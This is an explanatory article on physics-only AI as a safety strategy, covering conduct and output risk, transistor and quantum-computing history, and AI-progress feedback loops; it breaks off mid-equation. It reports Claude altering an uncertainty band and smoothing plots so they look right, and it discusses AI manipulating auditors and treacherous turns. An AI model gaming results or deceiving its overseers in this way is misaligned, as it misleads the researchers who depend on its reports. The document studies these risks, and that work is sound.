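# Physics-only AI and its effects on computing hardware, quantum codebreaking and AI progress

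## What a physics-only AI is and how physics becomes computing hardware

A physics-only AI is one that its developers train or permit to work only on physics problems, with no deliberate modelling of people. Some AI safety researchers, who study how to keep powerful AI from causing harm, consider this restriction a comparatively safe way to get useful work out of a very capable system. But physics research also leads to new computing hardware. The transistor came out of solid-state physics, and physics laboratories are now developing quantum computers, which may one day break much of the cryptography that protects the internet. This raises the question of whether an AI that answers only physics questions, and answers them honestly, could still make the world less safe.

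### Conduct risk and output risk

The question mixes two kinds of harm. Conduct risk is harm from what the AI itself does, such as deceiving its overseers. Output risk is harm from what people do with the AI's correct and honest results.

A language model can behave dishonestly even when its task is pure physics. In *Vibe physics* (2026), the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz described how he guided Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, through a calculation in quantum field theory using only text prompts. The aim was to repair a prediction about the shape of the debris from electron–positron collisions, at a point where the usual approximations fail. After three days Schwartz had a 20-page draft, which soon looked professional. When he read it closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make plots match instead of looking for the errors. He had asked for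 an uncertainty band that combined three standard sources of uncertainty, but Claude dropped one that it judged too large, then smoothed the curve to make it look nicer. The central formula was also wrong, but that seems to have been an ordinary mistake, since Claude had carried it over from a different physical system. The harm was little more than Schwartz's lost time, because he knew the field well enough to catch the problem. It is less clear whether a system with no idea of what people want would behave the same way. Claude learned from human writing and, under pressure, tended to give the answer that Schwartz seemed to want, so such a system might behave differently.

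Output risk can arise even when everyone involved behaves well. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes an open contest to reduce the resources needed for one step of a quantum attack on the digital signatures that Bitcoin and Ethereum use to authorise payments. More than a hundred participants, working with general-purpose AI agents, submitted designs. An automatic evaluator checked and scored each one, and verified improvements went onto a public leaderboard for others to build on. The resources needed fell substantially. In exchange, the designs accept a small error rate, as earlier published ones do, but they perform as the contestants claimed. One of the people behind the paper works at the Ethereum Foundation, which has a strong interest in keeping those signatures secure. Harm would follow only if somebody built a large enough quantum computer and ran the attack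 before the currencies changed their signatures, and no AI would need to deceive anyone for that to happen. The operator of a physics-only AI would have to decide whether designing quantum circuits counts as physics or computer science, which is debatable.

Most precautions address conduct. An overseer can test a system for honesty, inspect its internal workings or check its derivations line by line. None of this reduces output risk, and checking the derivations may well increase it, because other people can build on a result that experts have verified.

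### Three kinds of physics AI

The phrase "physics AI" covers systems that differ greatly in what they know about people.

A narrow model learns one type of prediction from simulations or measurements. McCabe, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Walrus*, trained a network with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on 19 simulated scenarios of fluid-like behaviour, from astrophysics and plasma physics to acoustics. Walrus takes in a few successive snapshots of a system, for instance the velocity of a fluid at every point of a grid, and predicts how the latest snapshot will change by the next time step:

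$$u_{t+\Delta t} \approx u_t + \mathcal{M}(U_t)$$

Here $u_t$ is the present state, $U_t$ is the recent run of snapshots and $\mathcal{M}$ is the trained network. Walrus doesn't receive the equations of the system, so it has to infer from the snapshots how fast things happen. To forecast further ahead, the user feeds each prediction back in as input, and small errors accumulate. McCabe and colleagues found that shifting the grid by a random amount at each step, then undoing the shift, cut the median long-range error by 54%. Walrus processes only numbers. It has no language and no occasion to learn about its users, so conduct risk in any ordinary sense hardly arises. Output risk remains, because engineers use simulations to improve designs of every sort.

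A general reasoner with no human models, meaning no representations of how people think, judge or behave, is hypothetical. It would work across physics as a good physicist does, choosing methods and combining ideas. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant called for more work on AI without such models, partly because a system that lacks them should be less able to manipulate the people who audit it. They suggested that training in artificially generated virtual worlds would be less likely to produce human models than training on human text and video. They also asked how, if such a system solved atomically precise manufacturing, anyone would use the solution to bring about a better future, a question that bears directly on output risk. They doubted that giving a few people or everyone access to a superintelligent system that does not encode their values would lead to a future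 that realises those values.

A general language model applied to physics is different from a physics-only AI, and such models already exist. Schwartz's collaborator was one. OpenAI describes another in *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026). The result concerns gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists describe a collision of gluons by an amplitude, from which they calculate how probable the collision is. Each gluon has a helicity, plus or minus, which is roughly the direction in which it spins about its line of travel. Many physicists expected the simplest contribution to the amplitude to vanish when exactly one gluon is minus and the rest are plus. *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026) proves that it does not vanish under restricted conditions and gives a compact formula for any number of gluons $n$, whereas the number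 of terms in the naive calculation grows as $n!$. According to the Harvard Gazette (2026), GPT-5.2 proposed the answer, a second OpenAI system proved it after running for 12 hours, and the physicists then spent a week analysing the solution, checking it by hand and writing it up.

Such a model is physics-only only in the sense that an operator can restrict it to discussing physics. It learned from a vast body of human writing, and it still has what it learned about people while it works on gluons. This leaves a gap in the evidence about how a physics-only AI would behave. The safety argument concerns a general reasoner with no models of people, but the systems available to study are either much narrower or contain extensive models of people. The difference matters less for the risks from an AI's output, since a correct formula is as useful to an engineer whichever system found it.

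### From a physical effect to a chip

Before a discovery in physics can become computing hardware, somebody has to find a material that shows the effect strongly and reliably, make a device from it, work out how to manufacture the device in quantity, and wire many devices together into a chip. The transistor, the electrically controlled switch used in nearly all computing hardware, went through all of these stages, though its developers sometimes returned to earlier ones.

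The field effect, one way to change how well a semiconductor conducts electricity, came before the devices that use it. A semiconductor is a substance, such as silicon, that conducts better than glass and worse than copper, and whose conductivity is easy to change. According to the magazine Invention & Technology, a thin film of semiconductor conducts much better when it forms one of a pair of strongly charged plates. A voltage in one place can then control a current in another. This is enough to make a switch, which turns a current on or off, and an amplifier, which uses a weak signal to control a strong current.

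Finding the right material took longer. An attempt with copper oxide in 1939 failed. Between 1945 and 1947, William Shockley's group at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, experimented with silicon and germanium crystals. In December 1947 two members of the group, John Bardeen and Walter Brattain, got a germanium amplifier to work. The industry switched from germanium to silicon in the mid-1950s. IEEE Spectrum's *The Lost History of the Transistor* describes this step as crucial. By then the pressing questions were more about how to grow a crystal, how pure it had to be and what happened at its surface than about why a semiconductor conducts.

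The transistor's design also changed. Bardeen and Brattain's version relied on fragile contacts between metal points and the crystal. Shockley thought it would be better to make the three working parts (the emitter, the base and the collector) as layers of a single piece of semiconductor, with a small current into the thin middle layer controlling a larger one between the outer layers. He was right in the long run, but the early layered transistors worked less well at high frequencies than the point-contact ones. Partly for that reason, Bell Labs waited more than a year, until July 1951, to announce them.

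The next obstacle was manufacturing. IEEE Spectrum's *The Silicon Dioxide Solution* recounts how Jean Hoerni, a physicist at the young firm Fairchild Semiconductor, addressed it by conceiving a flat transistor whose sensitive parts lie under a thin protective layer of silicon dioxide. Fairchild could print such transistors on a slice of silicon, or wafer, using lithography, in which light shone through a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating marks where to etch or treat the silicon. Because the transistors were flat and sat side by side, Fairchild could also easily connect neighbours with metal, and it went on to produce the first commercial integrated circuits, or chips.

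In 1959 Bell Labs researchers also used the oxide layer to make a transistor in which a charged plate on top of the oxide controls the current in the silicon underneath. This transistor used the field effect again, this time in a material and with a surface that suited it. Present-day processors consist largely of transistors descended from this one.

Physics gives way to materials science roughly between discovering an effect and choosing a material that uses it. Physicists establish that a charged plate changes the conductivity of a film and explain why. Materials scientists work out which substance to use and how to make it pure enough, and engineers work out how to make many identical devices at a price customers will pay. These roles overlap. Hoerni, for example, was a physicist whose great contribution was a manufacturing process. A rule that an AI may work only on physics could therefore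 confine it to the early stages of this chain or let it work on many of the later ones, depending on how broadly the operator defines physics.

### Qubits, errors and public-key cryptography

Quantum computers start from other physical effects. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit, its quantum counterpart, can be in a superposition of both, which physicists write as

$$\alpha|0\rangle + \beta|1\rangle, \qquad |\alpha|^2 + |\beta|^2 = 1.$$

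The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are amplitudes. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability $|\alpha|^2$ and 1 with probability $|\beta|^2$, and destroys the superposition. A set of $m$ qubits has $2^m$ amplitudes, one for each string of $m$ zeros and ones. As Long and colleagues explain, a measurement yields only one outcome, so a quantum computer can't simply try every answer at once and read off the right one. The designer of a quantum algorithm has to make the amplitudes interfere, as waves do, so that those of wrong answers mostly cancel and those of right answers add up. Only some problems have a structure that allows this.

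Real qubits are also unreliable. A physical qubit is a single hardware element that stores quantum information, such as a tiny superconducting circuit or an atom. Stray disturbances and imperfect control keep introducing errors into it. An ordinary computer can guard against errors by keeping copies of its data and comparing them, but an unknown quantum state cannot be copied, and inspecting it directly would destroy the superposition. Engineers instead spread the information of one reliable qubit, called a logical qubit, over many physical qubits.

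*A scalable and real-time neural decoder for topological quantum codes* (Senior, Edlich and colleagues, 2025) describes the surface code, the most widely studied error-correcting code on superconducting hardware. It has a grid of $d \times d$ data qubits, which hold the information, with $d^2 - 1$ measuring qubits in between. The measuring qubits repeatedly carry out parity checks, which compare adjacent data qubits without revealing the state of any one of them, so the superposition survives. If a check's result changes from one round to the next, an error has probably occurred nearby. The distance of the code, $d$, is the smallest number of physical errors that can corrupt the logical qubit without any check detecting them. A distance-3 grid takes 17 physical qubits, and a distance-11 grid takes 241. Enlarging the grid suppresses logical errors exponentially, but only if the physical error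 rate is below a certain threshold. Otherwise the added qubits introduce more errors than the code can correct.

A decoder is a program on an ordinary computer that infers from the pattern of failed checks whether the logical qubit needs correcting. On superconducting hardware a new round of checks arrives about every microsecond, and a decoder that falls behind builds up a backlog that ruins the computation. Senior and colleagues built a decoder called AlphaQubit 2, which is a narrow physics model in the sense above, with no knowledge of people. They trained it on many millions of simulated error patterns and, for tests on real hardware, tuned it further with measurements from Google's Willow quantum chip. It kept up with the microsecond rate up to distance 11 while running on commercially available AI chips. The results at larger distances come from simulations that assume a lower error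 rate than Willow's, so they show what the decoder could do on a machine that nobody has yet built. Even so, AlphaQubit 2 has made quantum computing a little more practical.

The security concern is that a large, reliable quantum computer could break public-key cryptography. This type of cryptography uses a pair of keys, a public one that the owner can share with anyone and a private one that the owner keeps secret. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes its two uses. One is key establishment, which lets two computers with no prior contact agree on a secret over an open line and then encrypt what they send each other. The other is the digital signature, which lets a recipient confirm that a payment order or a software update came from the holder of the private key and was not altered on the way.

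Both jobs rest on calculations that are easy to do but, as far as anyone knows, impractical for ordinary computers to reverse. RSA-2048, a widely used system, relies on the difficulty of factoring. Its public key contains the product of two secret primes, a number 2,048 binary digits long. ECC-256 relies on elliptic curves, whose points can be added together by a fixed rule. The private key is a number $k$, and the public key is the point $kG$, found by adding $k$ copies of a known point $G$. There are shortcuts for computing $kG$ from $k$, but no comparable shortcut is known for recovering $k$ from $kG$, a task called the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem.

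Shor's algorithm solves both problems efficiently on a quantum computer. A machine able to run it against RSA-2048 or ECC-256 is a codebreaking quantum computer, known in the literature as a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC). Its owner could work out private keys from public ones, then forge signatures and read traffic protected by those keys. Żarski and colleagues judge existing quantum devices to be far from this scale. The defence is post-quantum cryptography, which consists of public-key methods that run on ordinary computers. Cryptographers believe these methods will resist quantum attack, but nobody has proved it.

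Even if a physics-only AI reports its results honestly, its work could make the world less safe in two ways. First, it could lead to better devices and manufacturing processes, which give more computation per dollar. Developers can use that computation for any kind of AI system, including those not confined to physics. Second, it could lead to quantum computers that break cryptography. That danger depends on whether a codebreaking machine arrives before the world has replaced the systems it could break.

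## The view that physics is a safer domain for AI

People who have argued for keeping powerful AI to subjects such as physics were mostly worried about conduct risk. They reasoned that a system with little knowledge of people would have difficulty deceiving or manipulating them. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes one version of this idea, proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. The "genie" is an AI that carries out limited tasks for its user, and its designers prevent it from modelling minds, human or artificial, beyond an approved level of detail. It could still understand material objects and technology extremely well, which might be enough to achieve something of great consequence. Later researchers gave more specific reasons for thinking that such a system would be safer.

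### Auditing a system that does not know its auditors

Kumar and Garrabrant imagine using an artificial general intelligence, or AGI (an AI that can reason well about almost any subject), to design the public transport of a new city. The developers aren't sure the system is safe, so they first run it on data from invented cities. The designs look reasonable and come with supporting arguments and measurements. Kumar and Garrabrant think that whether the developers should trust the system with the real city depends on whether it uses a human model. A design that looks good probably is good if the system knows only about transport, but if it also knows what people approve of, it may have found a design that is better at winning approval than at moving passengers.

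They put this point in words, but Bayes' rule expresses it exactly. Let $G$ mean that a design is good and $L$ that it looks good to the auditors. Then

$$P(G \mid L) = \frac{P(L \mid G)\,P(G)}{P(L \mid G)\,P(G) + P(L \mid \neg G)\,P(\neg G)}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all designs are good and that 90% of the good ones pass an audit. If only 10% of the bad ones pass, a design that passes is good with probability 0.9. If the system has learned what impresses auditors and 60% of its bad designs pass, the probability falls to 0.6, so passing the same audit is weaker evidence that a design is good. Claude did something similar on a small scale when it smoothed Schwartz's uncertainty band, which improved the plot's appearance but made the physics worse.

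Avoiding human models would not remove the problem entirely. Developers who reject a flawed design will adjust the system and try again, and over many rounds this favours flaws they don't notice. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker because it acts only when people intervene, whereas a system with a human model can search for pleasing answers every time it runs.

Even a perfect audit of this kind shows only that a design does its job, so it leaves output risk where it was.

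### Bugs and the closeness of modelling to manipulation

Kumar and Garrabrant's second reason is that developers make mistakes, and some mistakes are worse in a system that knows what people want. They give the example of a programmer who gets the sign of an objective wrong, so the system pursues the opposite of what was intended. This would make a puzzle-solving AI bad at puzzles, but if the objective refers to human preferences, it could produce an AI that seeks out what people most dislike.

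Researchers at OpenAI once made this mistake while training the language model GPT-2 on human ratings. A bug flipped the sign of the reward, so training pushed the model toward low ratings. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of a penalty in the training objective, and the text stayed fluent. The raters were told to give sexually explicit text very low marks, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. The harm was slight, but the episode fits the argument because the model could fail in this way only because it had information about what people object to.

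Manipulation is the more serious case. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that developers will probably miss their intended design by a little, so they should want all similar designs to be safe too. A system that models people accurately differs only a little from one that uses the same model to manipulate them, whereas a system without a human model differs more. They also mention that a detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer, and that modelling people might slightly raise the chance that parts of the system develop their own aims.

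In one objection to the talk of closeness, a reader of the essay imagined a police analyst who trains a simple statistical model to predict which crimes detectives will solve. Hardly anyone would worry that the analyst had nearly built a machine for committing the perfect crime. The comparison is a little unfair, because a simple statistical model can't plan, but it does show that the argument needs a clearer definition of "close".

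### Telling physics apart from people

Scott Garrabrant, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, supplied one two years later in a recorded conversation with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind. He said his main point was that an overseer who looks inside a system would struggle to tell whether it is modeling people or manipulating them, rather than that a system which models people is likely to start manipulating them. He thought researchers might learn, with perhaps 20 years of serious effort, to distinguish a model thinking about physics from a model thinking about people. But he saw no hope of distinguishing a model that thinks about people in order to manipulate them from one that thinks about them for legitimate reasons.

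This is a better argument than the one from closeness because it depends on what the system thinks about rather than what it intends. If the system has no legitimate reason to think about people, the overseer can stop it as soon as it does, without working out why.

The argument depends on a test for whether a system is thinking about people, and nobody has a dependable one. Garrabrant suggested using something like mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another, to check how much the system's contents reveal about people. He added that ordinary mutual information is intractable to calculate in this case and that the right concept, which he tentatively called "logical mutual information", had not been invented yet. Arbital points out that the test would also have to catch every attempt to model a person, including attempts to model something that people have partly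 affected. If people have to approve each new topic by hand, a system that opens a new one every second would overwhelm them.

A system may also pick up information about people without anyone noticing. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever set it. Some readers of their essay suggested that strong pressure against modelling people could leave a system with only implicit, hard-to-find models of them. That would undermine Garrabrant's argument in particular, since a check on subject matter works only if the checker can recognise the forbidden subject.

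During the questions after the conversation, one participant said that a system that understands agents in general, meaning anything that pursues goals, might attack whoever was running it without knowing that they were human. Garrabrant agreed that reasoning about agents is already frightening, though less so than reasoning about humans, and Shah thought that a ban on human models should probably cover agents too. Neither knew whether a system could do very powerful science without reasoning about agents.

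### Hubinger's STEM AI

The best-known version of the proposal is "STEM AI" (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Evan Hubinger describes it as training a model only on abstract problems in these subjects, while using transparency tools, which inspect a network's internal workings, to make sure it isn't reasoning about anything else. He rates each proposal on two aspects of safety and two of competitiveness.

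He begins with outer alignment, the question of whether people would be happy with a model that really pursued its training objective. For STEM AI, he thinks the answer is probably no. The best possible solver of scientific problems would likely acquire goals that bring it into conflict with people, because resources and freedom from interference help to solve almost any problem.

Inner alignment is the problem of ensuring that training produces a model that pursues the intended objective. The hope is that a model that never considers anything outside its scientific sandbox won't develop dangerous goals in practice. Hubinger objects that a model that thinks only about permitted problems could still create another model that thinks about the rest of the world. Developers might try to prevent the model from searching internally for ways to reach a goal, or ensure that any such search ignores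 later consequences. He is unsure which approach is right, but expects either to be easier if the AI doesn't model humans.

Hubinger is also unsure whether the approach would be competitive. A team with a reasonable lead over its rivals would have to be able to afford the training, and in 2020 nobody knew whether machine learning would do as well at hard scientific problems as at language. The finished system would also have to do what people want from advanced AI. Hubinger calls this perhaps one of the biggest sticking points, since many jobs have little to do with science. But he adds that advances in areas such as protein folding or nanotechnology could bring larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI.

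Hubinger's last criticism is about output risk. Of the 11 proposals, only STEM AI could not help with research on aligning later systems, because its safety depends on its not thinking about people, which rules out thinking about how to align AI with them. He warns that the technology it produces could make advanced AI much easier to build without making it any more likely to be safe, which is the worry behind the hardware feedback loop. He suggests directing the system towards work that might assist alignment, such as emulating a human brain on a computer, but doubts whether that would be possible or would help.

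### Whether it can be built, is safer and is enough

In the 2021 conversation, Garrabrant broke his position into three claims: developers may be able to build a general system that only solves physics problems, such a system may be safer than the alternatives, and it may be enough to "save the world", by which he meant getting humanity safely through the arrival of very powerful AI. His position requires all three to be true. He didn't expect that they were, but he thought it likely enough to deserve a lot of attention. Shah was slightly more pessimistic about each claim.

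On whether a physics-only AI can be built, Shah pointed out that AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, already did superhuman scientific work without modelling people. He said he would still bet against training a system to reason well about science in general without learning from people, because developers would have to recreate something like evolution, and copying people is far easier. Garrabrant replied that programs have learned the board game Go without human models, by playing against themselves, and that something similar might work inside a physics simulator. He admitted that he didn't know how to get from there to a technology such as reliable brain scanning.

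The discussion of safety focused on how developers give a system feedback. For comparison, Garrabrant used iterated distillation and amplification, a proposed training method in which people break hard problems into easier ones with AI assistance and the AI learns to reproduce the result. Shah had initially thought that how much a system learns about people depends on its task and hardly at all on the training method, but he partly revised this view. Developers who reward only correct results reveal little about people, but those who also reward good reasoning have to convey what people consider good reasoning. Shah guessed that feedback on reasoning might give a physics system ten times as much information about people and a sales system 1% more, though he said he had made up the tenfold figure.

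Without feedback on its reasoning, a physics system may reach correct answers by methods nobody understands, but giving it that feedback teaches it about its overseers. Garrabrant regarded these as different kinds of risk and wasn't sure which was greater. He wanted researchers to study both, particularly because far fewer were working on AI without human models.

Shah thought it worth pushing AI towards tasks that need little modelling of people, such as physics and engineering, and away from those that need a great deal, such as sales and marketing. He saw this as largely separate from technical research. This proposal is much less demanding than STEM AI, and developers could act on it without first removing all knowledge of people from a system.

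He also worried about more capable systems. He mostly accepted that if a system were somewhat more intelligent than people, its ignorance of them would prevent a treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates until it is strong enough to act against its overseers. For a system far beyond that level, he feared the physics approach much more than the alternative. If such a system had goals, it might seek more resources, which would give it a reason to learn about the outside world, including people. It could learn about them very quickly, and nobody would have trained it to share human goals. Garrabrant replied that he did not want to rely on such systems forever. He saw them as a way to reach a better position, after which people would still have to work out how to give an AI their values.

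Garrabrant and Shah differed most over the alternatives. Both expected the physics approach to fail, but Garrabrant expected every other plan to fail too and preferred one whose risks were less well known. Shah judged the amplification method more than a hundred times as likely to work as the physics approach. He seems to have remained fairly optimistic about alignment. In December 2025, when he led AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, he told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that catastrophic misalignment was plausible but unlikely.

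### What the results would be good for

Steve Byrnes, another safety researcher, pressed Garrabrant on whether such a system would be useful. An AI that can't interact with people seemed uncompetitive to him, and unable to take over the world or solve all of alignment. He found the example of brain scanning helpful but not fully convincing, and asked for others. Shah agreed that such systems would probably be uncompetitive. An unsigned comment on the Arbital page says it would be shocking if people accepted such a large loss of performance for safety.

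Chip design is an example of a physics problem that quickly comes to involve people. To design a faster processor, an AI has to know how existing factories operate, what equipment is on sale, what software the processor must run and how buyers would judge it. The AI could work out some parts without knowing about human affairs, such as how heat spreads through a layer of material, but these are a small share of the job. Narrowing the AI's task strengthens the case that it will behave safely, but leaves more of the work to people or other AI systems.

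Garrabrant's answers about how physics AI could be useful mostly involved computing. He told Byrnes that he had no good story in terms of physics as it exists today. Instead, he imagined a universe in which reversing a particular hash, a function designed to be impractical to reverse, gives unlimited computing power. People could use that power to run an idealised procedure in which enormous numbers of simulated humans consult one another. He considered this much safer than an AI trained to approximate the procedure. He also gave a more concrete plan, which he called silly, of turning Jupiter into a supercomputer for the same purpose. Earlier, while discussing how to build a system without human models, he had thought it plausible that he could turn the problem of building a quantum computer into mathematical questions.

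Garrabrant meant these as thought experiments, not as forecasts of what a physics AI would produce. But his examples, vast computing power and quantum computers, are also what critics of physics research fear. He assumed that whoever obtained the computing power would use it for something safe. If the results were published or sold, other developers could use them to train any AI they liked.

Other participants discussed the use of powerful physics more directly. Ben Pace suggested that someone who had invented nuclear weapons in 1800 could have gained a great strategic advantage, and not only through the weapons themselves. Shah doubted that this would be easy for anyone who wasn't already a major power. Donald Hobson saw no way to take over the world with such weapons without massive collateral damage. Joe Collman added that taking control would not make the next AI safer.

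This makes it hard to defend physics-only AI as both safe and sufficient. Garrabrant's third claim requires the results to be powerful enough to change the world's situation. The more powerful they are, the more harm they can do if malicious people get them, or if well-meaning people use them to build AI faster. Weak results would carry little output risk, but they would also give little reason to build the system. A defender could reply that the right people might keep the results to themselves, but that depends on secrecy and institutions, and the AI's lack of human models doesn't make it more likely.

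### Physics systems that learned from people

Hubinger left open whether machine learning would handle science as well as it handles language. Much of the progress since then has come from language models that learned to do science. In October 2026 OpenAI's general model GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026). A leading expert would need almost a day for a typical problem, according to the physicists who set the test, and the model's average cost was under $3. Its scores barely changed without internet access, which the physicists took as a possible sign that it had absorbed much of the scientific literature. In The Decoder's *2026 will be for science what 2025 was for software engineering*, Kevin Weil, who leads OpenAI's science team, says that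 the earlier GPT-5.2 "has read substantially every paper written in the last 30 years".

The safety argument fits language models trained on human text poorly, because they keep their knowledge of people even when confined to physics. An auditor still has to worry that an answer merely looks right. Training them on more physics doesn't help. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used automatically constructed physics problems to raise a language model's accuracy on a scientific benchmark from 61% to 72%, but the model had learned from human text first. A developer who wanted a general physics AI without models of people would have to give up that initial training, and with it most of what has made recent systems good at physics.

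The results show that learning from people is currently the easiest way for a system to do physics well, as Shah expected, but not that it is the only way. The general models also still have limits as physicists. Zhang and colleagues also tested five models on working out what follows when the conditions of a known theory change. Without tools, the models completely solved from under 19% to about 74% of the problems, depending on the model, and conceptual errors persisted even with tools. Suvrat Raju, one of the physicists in Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟*, said that current models lack scientific taste, the ability to pick a question worth studying.

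Human audits of AI's physics work are proving slow and fallible. The physicists who tested GPT-6 Astra at first marked several of its correct answers wrong because their own solutions contained errors. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* describes a Yale-led review of 250 benchmark answers that graders had marked wrong, of which only 12 contained a physics error by the model. Sky News Arabia reports that two language models drafted a paper on high-energy physics within hours, and that people needed weeks to check it. Physicists who keep finding that the model was right may start to check it less carefully, which would be unwise with a system that has also learned what convinces them. Logan Wright of Yale, whose team lets Claude control the laser pulses in an experiment on a rubidium atom, expects that AI will soon design an experiment that people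 can't understand. An auditor would have to judge such an experiment mostly by its appearance.

### Recent defences of narrow scientific AI

Some researchers still favour AI that learns from nature instead of text, though usually because they expect it to work better. In Quanta Magazine's *The Physicist Working to Build Science-Literate AI* (2025), Miles Cranmer of the University of Cambridge says he was sceptical of a language model for astrophysics because a system that handles numbers poorly won't be much use for simulating enormous bodies of fluid. In 2023 he and more than two dozen other scientists launched Polymathic AI, which develops general models for scientific data. He acknowledges that such data are scarcer than ordinary text and that machine learning performs badly in situations unlike those in its training data, which is a serious weakness in a tool for discovering new physics.

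In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues make a more recent safety proposal, a "Scientist AI" that forms theories about the world and estimates the probability of various answers but has no lasting goals and takes no actions. They rely on the absence of agency, whereas Kumar and Garrabrant rely on the absence of human models. The design may be more useful because it can address questions outside physics. It faces a similar difficulty, since agency comes in degrees and a system might acquire some unintentionally. Its correct answers would also carry the same output risk as any other system's.

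The company Accelerated Understanding has come closer than most to building a physics-only AI. NDTV's *AI Founders Turned Down Bezos' Billions To Build Physics-First Model* reports that the company's system learned to predict physical phenomena in space and time using neural operators, networks that learn how one continuous quantity, such as a temperature field, determines another. Anima Anandkumar, one of the founders, contrasts this "nature-centric view" with the human-centred view of intelligence behind language models. If this description is accurate, the system has little opportunity to learn how to deceive anyone. One of the first uses the company has in mind is choosing materials and temperatures to make chips perform better, with less trial and error in the laboratory.

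## The view that better hardware physics speeds up AI

If a physics-only AI finds a way to make better chips, AI developers will be among the first customers. They can use the cheaper computation to train stronger AI models and to run more copies of them. Those models can then do more physics research, so the next improvement in chips arrives sooner.

One can accept that better chips speed up AI without believing that the process is self-reinforcing. A single improvement might bring powerful AI forward by a few months. Showing that the process would reinforce itself, and so could keep getting faster, takes much more evidence.

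### Whether faster hardware is a bad thing

Faster progress does harm only if people need the extra time, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that they do. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's guide to the relevant pages, he thought faster hardware would probably make the arrival of advanced AI both earlier and more dangerous. Developers with plenty of computation can get results by brute force, without understanding much about the system they are building. Cheap computation also gives a better chance to small projects, which Bostrom expected to care less about safety.

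He also worried that hardware could build up before there was software to make full use of it. In *Why we need friendly AI* (2014), Luke Muehlhauser and Bostrom imagine that computing power keeps doubling while the software for general intelligence proves very hard to write. When somebody writes it, there is plenty of cheap hardware to run it on, and copies of the AI soon outnumber people. This scenario fits conditions today less well than it did those in 2014. Demand for AI chips continues to outstrip supply, according to *Our latest work*, a list of publications from Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI. Little hardware is idle, although new software could still suddenly make existing chips far more productive.

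Bostrom saw one advantage in a rapid transition, that it would be more likely to leave a single decision-maker in charge, but he still thought more hardware was bad on balance. He was counting the interests of future people. Someone who cares mainly about people alive now might prefer speed, because advanced technology could save some of them from dying.

Kenzi Amodei raised a different objection in the reading group's guide. Nobody has seen any sign of alien civilisations, which suggests that some step on the way to spreading across space is extremely hard to survive. If humanity hasn't reached that step yet, runaway AI is unlikely to be what makes it so dangerous, since such an AI would spread visibly. Other dangers would then deserve more attention, and delaying AI would leave people exposed to them for longer. This is a lot to infer from the lack of visible aliens, and it doesn't address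 Bostrom's point about small projects. That point applies particularly to physics, because cheaper chips help every developer, while higher spending helps the richest most.

### Where physics enters the process

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three feedback loops by which AI could improve AI. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean very fast progress driven by such a loop.

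| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research on algorithms, data and training | About three months to train a new model | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Research and design at firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Many months to adapt factories and print enough new chips | About 65% |
| Chip production | Building and running factories, from mining onwards | Years to build a new factory | About 80% |

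Davidson and colleagues describe the percentages as very rough. They assume that AI has taken over all the work in the second column, and they leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles. They put the chance of acceleration at about 75% with software and chip technology combined, and at about 90% with all three. Better chips could keep AI improving after software research had slowed, so the other loops can matter even if the software loop fails.

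A physics-only AI would do only some of the work in the chip technology loop. Nvidia can often send a new chip design to the factory without delay. ASML, which makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print circuit patterns, has to build and install new machines before its research has any effect. Basic materials science can take far longer to reach a chip, and Davidson and colleagues think it drives less of the progress than chip design or ASML's research. If they are right, an AI confined to fundamental physics would work on the slowest part of the loop and one of the less productive parts. The AI would have a larger role if its operator counted lithography as physics.

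They expect AI to take over software research first. Software researchers can test an idea entirely on a computer, and AI companies can record how their own staff work. Hardware researchers have to run physical experiments, and they often pass on their skills in person, so an AI has less to learn from. By the time AI can do most hardware research, software research may already have changed a great deal.

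Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, explains why an AI that can't improve itself might still belong to such a loop. Drexler pictures many separate AI services, each performing a particular task, instead of one agent that rewrites its own code. In a 2018 talk at the EA Global conference, he described a shared base of AI technology that advances step by step as developers use each new technique in their work. Returning to *Reframing Superintelligence* several years later, he called automated research the most direct path to an intelligence explosion and said that self-transforming agents have no natural role in it. A physics-only AI could provide one of the services Drexler describes, even if it knew nothing about people and had no access to its own code.

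### When the loop keeps itself going

Each improvement in hardware lets AI do more research, but it also uses up one of the easier ideas, so the next improvement takes more work. Hardware progress accelerates only if the amount of research grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply a standard economic model of innovation to AI algorithms. The same model works for hardware. Let $H$ be price-performance, the computation that a dollar of hardware provides, and let $R$ be research effort. Leaving out a constant,

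$$\frac{dH}{dt} = R^{\lambda} H^{1-\beta}.$$

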